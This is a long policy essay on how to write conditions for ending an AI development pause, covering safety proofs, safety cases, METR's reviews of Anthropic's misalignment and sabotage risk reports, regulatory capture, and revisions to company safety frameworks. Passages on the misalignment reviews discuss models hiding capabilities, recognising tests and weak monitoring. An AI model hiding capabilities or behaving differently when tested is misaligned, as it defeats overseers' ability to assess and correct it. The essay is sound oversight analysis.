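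David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

A proof that an AI system is safe depends on a correct specification and an accurate model of the world. Suppose an AI system controls a hospital drug pump, and its makers prove that it never delivers more than ten millilitres an hour. Even if the proof is flawless, a patient could die because the limit was too high for a child (an error in the specification) or because a nurse loaded a different drug (an error in the world model). Careful engineers can fix both errors for a pump. For a general-purpose assistant, proving that "no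 output contributes to anyone's death" would require a formal definition of "contributes" and a model of what millions of readers might do with what they read.

The main objection to provable safety as a release condition is that a proof requires knowing which effects of an AI system to forbid and having a reliable model of society. Recent progress has made this objection clearer. Anthropic has announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result in number theory, which Claude wrote largely by itself in 11 days. Systems that can do this should make the verifier's work much easier, but they don't meet either of those requirements. Tegmark and Omohundro's version is also less promising now that researchers have retreated from full reverse-engineering, because it depends on first extracting the algorithm that the AI system has learned.

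Finke suggests that a condition of this kind could require guarantees for a class of systems able to deliver a significant share of AI's economic benefits. Such guarantees would be strong evidence of safety if the specification were good, but Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach. Proofs could help sooner with the software used for verification, such as programs that seal a test inside a processor or record what a data centre's chips have done, because its task is fairly simple and clear. A treaty could require proof that this software performs its task correctly before rival governments rely on it.

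### Arguments that outsiders can attack

None of these kinds of evidence is enough alone, so somebody must combine them. In several dangerous industries, the operator does this by writing a safety case. This is a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The British government began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, and a regulator can reject the explanation.

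A safety case can fail if its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A safety case works only if somebody competent tries to find the flaws in its argument.

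Anthropic has published several arguments of this type. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe by acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". They released it with an internal review and a review by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 divides its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims. Among these are claims that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably contain some kinds of harm.

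Numbering the claims helps critics see which ones to challenge. For example, Anthropic calls unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but uses only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in the four supporting claims. Those claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the company trained the current models, and its assessment of them. Several modest pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. If each one cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of five, four together would cut them by a factor of 625. But if all four reflected the same underlying fact, the odds would fall only fivefold. A reviewer should therefore ask whether one mistake, such as underestimating how often models recognise tests, would undermine several of the claims.

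If the condition for lifting a pause is a safety case, nobody has to list the right tests years in advance, because the developer uses the best evidence available when the time comes. But this makes the condition less specific, since it then depends on whether an assessor finds the argument convincing. Assessors sometimes do not. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk from AI automating research was very low, and METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

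### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report provided a practical test of outside verification. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, examined the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low in July 2026.

METR had Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. It based its review on that document alone and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

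METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The withheld examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

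If a treaty had said that a pause would end when an independent assessor agreed that the catastrophic risk from current models was low, METR's finding would have met that condition. But confidence based on limited capability disappears when the pause ends and developers build stronger systems. A better clause would require the assessor to conclude, without relying on the weakness of today's models, that the risk would stay low at the next level of capability. By that standard, METR's review is an argument against lifting the pause. METR also doubted the methods. A test that might not detect danger has an unknown false-pass rate, so passing it can't justify much under the release rule given earlier.

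METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, was a second review with far better access. It drew on extensive non-public data and the private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

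Readers could check less of the reasoning in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A rival government deciding whether to lift a pause would want to see that material, but Anthropic's reason for withholding it would apply most strongly to such a government.

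## Resistance to capture by those who want release

In both of its reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low. Such agreement isn't enough to show that a developer has captured its reviewer, because an honest assessor will also agree with a developer that is right. Anyone who wants to protect a release condition from capture needs a way to tell honest agreement from capture.

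### Telling capture from agreement

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in 1971. He argued that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. His examples included limits on the weight of lorries and licences to practise a trade, which can protect some businesses from competitors. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, observe that recent complaints are mostly about firms getting rules weakened or left unenforced instead, which they call corrosive capture.

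If a developer engineered an early end to a pause, that would be corrosive capture. Stigler's kind of capture could also occur if a leading company lobbied for a release condition that only it could afford to meet, so that the pause would continue for everyone else.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as consistently directing regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges it should:

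- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A motive for capture is not enough to show that capture happened. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because the older it got, the more it would see things the railways' way. Writers have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer expected capture. Olney's prediction is still relevant to designing an assessor for a pause that could last decades.

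By this test, METR's agreement with Anthropic is not evidence of capture. METR also published criticisms that Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted, and nobody has shown that lobbying changed METR's conclusions.

Drafters can make the test easier to apply. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining the public interest by the laws a legislature has passed, so that capture means steering policy away from a law's purpose. A treaty that states the purpose of the pause would provide a similar standard. Before any developer applies, the assessor could also publish the evidence it will require. If it later accepted less, everyone could see the change and ask who had wanted it.

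Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. It is weak if the regulation still does more good than having none, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. That is more reassuring about a regulator that makes thousands of decisions, where a few bad ones may do limited harm, than about lifting an AI pause, where one bad decision could do serious harm.

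### Drafting the criterion

Capture can first happen when negotiators write the condition. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that policymakers consider, was the channel of influence mentioned most often, in 15 interviews.

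Companies can capture a release condition by publishing their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for regulation. One former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors would have to spend more. A release condition drafted this way might say that developers can resume "once they have completed the evaluations in their published safety policies", which some developers would meet on the first day.

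Small changes to a definition can matter as much. An interviewee at a European think tank described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) say in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped to draft, grew weaker at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. These researchers are open critics of the industry, and ordinary compromise could also have weakened the code.

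The staffer added that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. This is a problem for drafters who want a specific condition. Twenty detailed tests leave an assessor less room for favouritism than the phrase "adequately safe", but the people best able to write the tests mostly work for developers. One remedy is to have outsiders choose what the tests must establish before asking developers how to run them. Drafting will then take longer, and the outsiders may ask for something that nobody can measure.

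### Supplying the evidence

An honest assessor can still reach the wrong conclusion if a developer controls what it sees. Experts in nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues mentioned information management, such as a company withholding details of how it trained a model while publicising the model's most beneficial uses. Experts in ten interviews mentioned industry influence on academic research, which often depends on companies for money and computing power. A release condition that relies on published research would be vulnerable to this influence even if every paper were accurate, because funders affect which questions researchers study.

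A company might also overwhelm an assessor with documents, though there is little sign of this in AI policy so far. Only one interview mentioned it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 U.S. government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Every type of commenter cited its own work, though a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of these self-citations.

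These results suggest that open consultation is not the main route to capture. But Tran and colleagues counted citations, and most of the sources cited are available to anyone. An assessor deciding whether to lift an AI pause would mainly need training records, internal test results and the models themselves, which only the developers have. A developer could mislead the assessor by choosing which true documents to hand over.

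The assessor needs the right to choose what it examines. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while collecting material for METR, so even a routine outside request can lead a company to find something it had missed. But each additional person given access to a model's weights or training methods could leak them.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence about how to protect an assessor comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required certain highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The rules already included some safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

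*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Independent measurements showed that 29% of audits under the existing system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them all.

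Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
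- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings, so accurate readings put those plants at the greatest risk.

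Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors. This helps anyone designing an assessor, because it is much easier to write rules about payment than to identify people who will resist pressure.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, though other evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with spot checks. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still skip the measurements.

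An AI pause differs from Gujarat in ways that weaken these protections. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, so a plant could not easily win over all of them in advance. Choosing at random among three AI auditors would achieve much less, because a developer could offer all three other work. Spot checks are also more effective when there are many reports. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, there was an 89% chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of them. A pause might end based on a single report, so a second team would always have to check it.

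The engineers could also measure the same chimney again. A second team of AI assessors could repeat a test and confirm the score, but it has no instrument for measuring whether the system is safe. Spot checks would therefore catch invented results more reliably than they would catch generous interpretations of real ones.

### What Illinois requires of AI auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first U.S. state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the duty begins in 2028 for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above 10²⁶ operations. The auditor checks each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework, but this is a narrower question than whether its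 models are safe.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Chance | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result |
| Check on the auditor | Little in practice | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | The auditor must disclose its methods and conflicts of interest |
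| What the government receives | The full report | The full report | A redacted report |

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, which is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the experiment. The law forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prevents the crudest kind of bribe by banning payment for a particular result. But the auditor will still want the developer to hire it again next year, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

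The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It can also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. An official who suspected a lenient audit might therefore have trouble checking it against the evidence.

The arrangement may be adequate for compliance audits. A poor audit does limited damage, and the law's drafters could reasonably avoid a more elaborate system for a profession that barely exists. Ending a pause on the word of an auditor chosen this way would be much riskier.

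A treaty could adapt the Illinois model fairly easily. Once the law takes effect in 2027, the state will charge large developers a fee to cover its administrative costs, and a similar levy could pay assessors from a common fund. Developers would then have a reason to lobby whoever set the levy and controlled the fund. Random assignment would also send some assessors to companies they know little about, and they would need time to learn how those companies work. Congress is also considering independent audits, in a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, according to DLA Piper.

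### Pressing the decider

Even when an independent assessor writes a sound report, companies can still put pressure on whoever decides whether to lift the pause. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, and that 77% of the registered meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI that year were with industry. Companies can also hire people with connections. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser and shareholder at the AI company Mistral, and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements of the EU's AI Act.

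The sums have since grown. Birhane and colleagues report that a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. They counted 249 instances of tactics and arrangements that can enable capture in 100 news articles, but did not try to measure how much capture takes place. By Carpenter and Moss's test, such a count can show that companies try to influence policy, but not that they changed it for the worse. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think industry had captured U.S. AI policy, although many worried about its influence.

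A pause would concentrate this pressure on one decision. Finke notes that a fixed expiry date gives interested groups a date to coordinate their lobbying around. A scheduled review would do the same.

Sometimes the person who decides whether a condition has been met wants release from the start, without any outside pressure. In December 1981, during El Salvador's civil war, the U.S. Congress made military aid to the country's government conditional on its human rights record. For the aid to continue, President Reagan had to certify every six months that the government was, among other things, making a "concerted and significant effort" to respect human rights and gaining control over its armed forces. Reagan considered the aid essential to defeating left-wing guerrillas.

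Reagan first certified progress on 28 January 1982. The previous day, The New York Times and The Washington Post had reported that Salvadoran soldiers had massacred civilians around the village of El Mozote. American officials told Congress that they had no evidence to confirm a massacre, though the embassy's investigators had not reached the village. Exhumations and a UN-backed truth commission later established that soldiers had killed hundreds of people. Reagan certified progress three more times by July 1983, while human rights groups continued to document killings by the army and allied death squads. When Congress voted to extend the requirement that autumn, he blocked the bill by leaving it unsigned.

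The condition failed to restrain the president mainly because he both assessed whether it was met and made the decision. The wording also helped him, since a government can make an "effort" while its soldiers go on killing. He had a reason to avoid an honest refusal, which would have cut off an ally in the middle of a war. Congress could have overruled him only by passing a new law, probably over his veto. The requirement still had some value because it gave members of Congress a regular occasion to question officials about the killings.

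An AI pause would repeat this mistake if it ended when a president certified that AI was "making significant progress towards safety". A president who feared losing a race with China would have a strong reason to sign. Congress could instead have a body that the president can't dismiss judge whether the condition has been met, and allow the president to lift the pause only if that body finds that it has. But an assessor who would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay may become too cautious. An elected government may also object to losing control over a national security question.

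A weaker version would let the president overrule the assessor but require the president to publish reasons. This would make pressure more visible but would not prevent it, and it would work only if the assessor could publish too. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's first review, and a treaty should not give any developer that power. Some evidence would have to stay secret to protect a company's methods or to avoid helping people build weapons, so the public would still have to accept part of the argument on trust.

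### A second opinion on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led regulators around the world to ground the aircraft. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the design in 2017, leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. European regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval, as countries with big aircraft industries usually rely on each other's.

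After the crashes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) stopped relying on the FAA. It insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, reviewed more of the flight controls than Boeing had proposed to change, and sent its own pilots to fly the aircraft. The agencies worked alongside each other and shared much of the evidence, but each made its own decision.

Boeing wanted the 737 MAX back in service quickly. In December 2019 the FAA's head told the company that its timetable was unrealistic and raised the perception that its public statements were meant to hurry the agency. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021 with slightly different requirements. For example, EASA explicitly allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that could distract them in an emergency. Because EASA made its own decision, European passengers no longer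 had to rely on a regulator whose earlier approval had failed, and Boeing could not get the aircraft back into European service by persuading the FAA alone. This doesn't show that the FAA would have approved an unsafe aircraft by itself.

Suppose two assessors each wrongly approve 10% of unsafe AI systems and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent and the pause ends only when both approve, 1% of unsafe systems get through. If a developer captured one assessor, its unsafe system would still have only a 10% chance of approval. However, requiring both approvals would hold back 19% of safe systems instead of 10%. If both assessors relied on the same test results from the developer, their errors would tend to coincide and the second assessment would add much less protection.

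Independent assessors can also have their own interests. EASA oversees Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so an American could have suspected it of delaying the MAX to help a European company. Assessors from the United States and China would face far stronger suspicions. Europe could also keep the MAX out of its own airspace while the plane flew in the United States, but no country could keep out the effects of an uncontrolled superintelligence. A second AI assessor would therefore need the power to block release everywhere, and other governments would find that much harder to accept.

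### Who is left to judge

The main objection to all these safeguards is that the people competent to judge AI safety mostly work for developers, used to, or hope to. An assessment body that excluded them might be independent but unable to understand the evidence. One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI resembles nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible specialists had ties to the industry. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors for Illinois, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI specialists may lack audit experience or independence.

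The objection is partly right, but companies have a reason to exaggerate it. In seven of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts raised the influence that industry gains from its status. One described company executives dismissing outside specialists as out of date and insisting that only the people who build AI understand it. METR's reviews are a counterexample to that claim, because METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments that the company had not resolved.

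Cooling-off rules reduce conflicts of interest but worsen the shortage of qualified assessors. Suppose an assessor earns $250,000 a year and could earn $1 million at a developer. A rule that bars her from joining one for two years after she leaves would cost her up to $1.5 million, so many good candidates would refuse the job unless the assessor's employer made up some of the difference. A bar on recent developer employees becoming assessors would exclude some of the people who know the newest systems best. A compromise would let these former employees give evidence and answer questions, but not vote on the finding.

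*Both eyes open* (2023) proposes a market of private regulators with overlapping duties, on the grounds that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them. That might be true if a public body assigned the regulators. But if developers could choose their own, the market might work like Gujarat's old audit market, where lenient auditors got more customers.

Governments and foundations can train more independent specialists, and Wei and colleagues recommend doing so with funding that does not come from industry. Training them would take years, but a pause might allow enough time. In the meantime, an assessor could ask engineers at rival companies to look for flaws in a developer's system, since they have the skills and a commercial reason to find them. This would work best when a single company asks to go ahead. When the question is whether to lift the pause for everyone,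 the rivals all want it lifted, and the assessor would need critics with nothing to gain from release.

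## Stability: whether the condition can be rewritten during the pause

A release condition is stable if the people it restricts can't easily change it during the pause. Suppose a company promises not to train a larger model until paid testers have spent 3,000 hours attacking its safeguards without success, and a tester breaks through after 2,000 hours. If the company can then cut the requirement to 1,500 hours, the promise doesn't restrain it, however accurate and specific the wording is.

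The temptation to rewrite a condition is greatest when it starts to restrict developers. A strict condition doesn't restrict a developer while its models are far below the threshold. Once the condition would hold back a nearly finished model, the developer has a commercial reason to find fault with the wording, and may sincerely believe the faults are real.

A condition that nobody could change would also be dangerous. As algorithms improve, a fixed compute cap permits more capable systems every year, and a test that measures danger well today may be useless once models can distinguish it from ordinary use. Drafters need to allow corrections based on new knowledge while blocking changes that only suit those the pause restricts. This is hard because people who want to loosen a condition for convenience can claim that new knowledge justifies the change.

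### Companies that write their own conditions

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, voluntary documents that describe what they will do if their models become dangerous. Conditions are least stable in these frameworks, because the developer writes the condition, judges whether it has been met, and can rewrite it.

In an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Sanders (2026) quoted their promises to halt and told them to "stand by your words". But Anthropic had withdrawn the promise he quoted more than five months before the letter. The table compares the main commitments, using his letter, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026).

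| Framework | When the company would stop | What would let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | When its ability to build larger models outstrips its ability to follow the matching safety procedures | Following the procedures, or an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless rival |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | When it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of its lead |
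| OpenAI, 2025 | When a model's capabilities reach a "critical" threshold | Strong safeguards, which OpenAI may judge against competitors' practices |
| Meta, 2025 | When a model reaches the "critical" risk threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Mitigation, or a finding that the model does not "uniquely enable" the harm |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No clear, binding commitment to stop | It may argue that it adds little to the risk competitors already create |

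All four companies' promises take competitors' actions into account. This is understandable, since a company that stops alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer. But these clauses make each promise depend on the least careful developer. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards in a given year. If their promises are unconditional, each company has a 90% chance of holding back. If each may go ahead once any other has, each promise binds only while all five hold back, and the chance of that is 59%.

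Stelling and colleagues, then at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the results for consistency. One criterion was a clear policy of pausing development until the company had sufficient controls. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50% on it, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI lost marks because it did not address withdrawing models already in use. xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Across all 65 criteria, scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

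These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could score well and never stop. The standard is also deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might score vague passages differently. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the 2026 revision.

Two companies changed their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates". It also changed a promise that red-teaming and revised threat models "will" update its safety arguments to a statement that monitoring "may" lead to updates. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking ability, and xAI's final framework, released in August, omitted the thresholds. The timing doesn't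 prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but outsiders can't rule that out without a published explanation.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels, each a set of protections for models of a given level of danger. If the company's models advanced faster than its protections, it would pause until the protections caught up. Anthropic never fully defined the higher levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still left the requirements of the fourth level to be explained in a future update.

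Anthropic broadened the exceptions in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as models improved. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the "extreme emergency" exception of 2023 became a much broader clause in the second version, published in October 2024. Under this clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the U.S. government to regulate.

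Anthropic also changed what it had to achieve. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough below the thresholds, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its third level of security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated that level the same month. Anthropic said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

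In February 2026 the company removed the general promise to pause. It moved the most demanding protections into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them alone. It kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. It argued mainly that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

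Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and had helped develop the original idea of such policies, gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought Anthropic might have to pause for years to protect its models from state-backed hackers, as the higher levels seemed to require, and the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He also expected that a unilateral pause would persuade nobody. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices build biological or chemical weapons. Nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

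Karnofsky's most important argument for the design of a release condition is that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Everyone knew that declaring a model over the capability threshold could force a very costly pause, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. If he is right about the pressure, a condition that nobody can rewrite may lead people to bend the assessment instead. But this is as much a reason to have somebody else assess the risk as to loosen the condition. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they also propose changes to the policy.

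Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and so made future agreements between companies and governments harder. He prefers an open reversal to a quiet breach. He cites an exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the company's conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He nevertheless considers the old policy "obviously unworkable", and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it but should be held accountable for breaking its promise.

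Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it was more binding. He also rejects the idea that the company can revise its policy at any time, because this revision took a year of hard work. That work did make revision harder, but it was all internal, and no outsider had a vote. Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively, then became more positive. They think dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, but they already doubted that it would ever pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

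The new policy still contains two narrower promises to delay. If strong safety arguments can be made by all the competitors that have equally powerful models or soon will, Anthropic will wait until it matches them. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it has such an argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival could therefore end the second delay by catching up, even if nobody's models had become safer.

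Anthropic also revised its definition of automated AI research, the threshold that triggers these promises, in April and July 2026. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". That may well be true, but it means the company is changing the threshold as its models approach it.

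### Wisconsin's "Prove It First" law

A developer can't rewrite a condition that is set in law, but legislators can. Copper and gold often occur in sulphide ores, which can form acid when mining exposes them to air and water. In 1998 Wisconsin barred new sulphide mines until an applicant could show that such a mine in the United States or Canada had operated for ten years without polluting water, and that one had been closed for ten years without doing so. The state's Department of Natural Resources had to verify the evidence. According to Sierra Club's *History and background*, the law passed 29 to 3 in the state Senate and 91 to 6 in the Assembly.

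The department soon made the condition easier to meet without any change to the text. It decided that an applicant could use one mine to meet the requirement for ten years of operation and a different mine to meet the requirement for ten years after closure. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argues that legislators clearly meant a single mine to meet both. A company that wanted to mine near the town of Crandon offered mines in Arizona, California and northern Canada as its examples, but two Native American tribes bought the site in 2003 and the application ended. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Gov. Walker Signs Bill Lifting Mining Moratorium* (2017) reports that the department had by then never issued a final ruling that any applicant met the requirements.

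Mining companies and their allies then sought the law's repeal, arguing that it was effectively a ban, as critics had said, and that the state was losing investment to its neighbours. The legislature repealed it in 2017, by 19 votes to 14 in the Senate and 53 to 38 in the Assembly. Governor Scott Walker signed the repeal, although he had supported the original law as a member of the Assembly, according to Wisconsin Radio Network's *2017 in review* (2017).

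The new law replaced the requirement for a record of past performance with a requirement for a prediction. The department must now find that a mine's proposed technology is "capable" of complying with pollution laws, according to *Governor Walker Signs "Mining for America" Bill into Law in Rhinelander*, a press release from the governor's office published by Urban Milwaukee. An AI developer would likewise find it easier to argue that its safeguards could work than to show that they had worked for ten years.

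### Britain's five tests for easing lockdown

The British government never put its five tests for easing the first Covid-19 lockdown into law, so it could change them by publishing new wording. The tests, which ministers announced on 16 April 2020, were that hospitals could cope, that deaths and infections were falling, that supplies of Covid tests and protective equipment would meet demand, and that easing the restrictions would not risk a second peak.

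Two versions of the last test circulated. HuffPost UK's *The Five Lockdown Tests* reports that the government's document first ruled out any change that would "risk a second peak of infections", and that in late April officials added "that overwhelms the NHS", Britain's health service. Critics suspected that ministers were preparing to ease the lockdown. But Walter, an activist for an opposition party, quotes the 16 April announcement in *Covid19 five tests* as already mentioning the NHS, so the government may have been restoring words that its document had left out.

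The extra words made the test easier to pass. The UK government's *COVID-19 Press Conference Slides* (2020) show that the share of ventilator beds occupied by Covid-19 patients peaked at 41% in April. On that measure, a second peak as bad as the first would fail the shorter version of the test but could pass the longer one. PoliticsHome's *Will lifting the lockdown now contribute to a second wave of coronavirus?* points out that the longer version did not rule out a second peak. The government could also make the longer version easier to pass by expanding the health service, even if just as many people caught the disease.

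Walter noticed another change on 5 May, when the spoken version of the fourth test no longer mentioned testing or protective equipment, though the official slides still did. On 28 May the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced that the country had passed all five tests. Estimated daily hospital admissions in England had fallen from 3,121 to 475, which was real evidence of progress. But the same government had written the tests, judged whether they were met and made the decision, so nobody outside it could insist on one version.

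### Making a condition harder to rewrite

The simplest protection is a single official text, with a dated record of every change and the reason for it. Stelling and colleagues recommend this for company frameworks because it helps outsiders tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding. Anthropic keeps such a record, but it only promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so critics may learn of a change too late to influence it.

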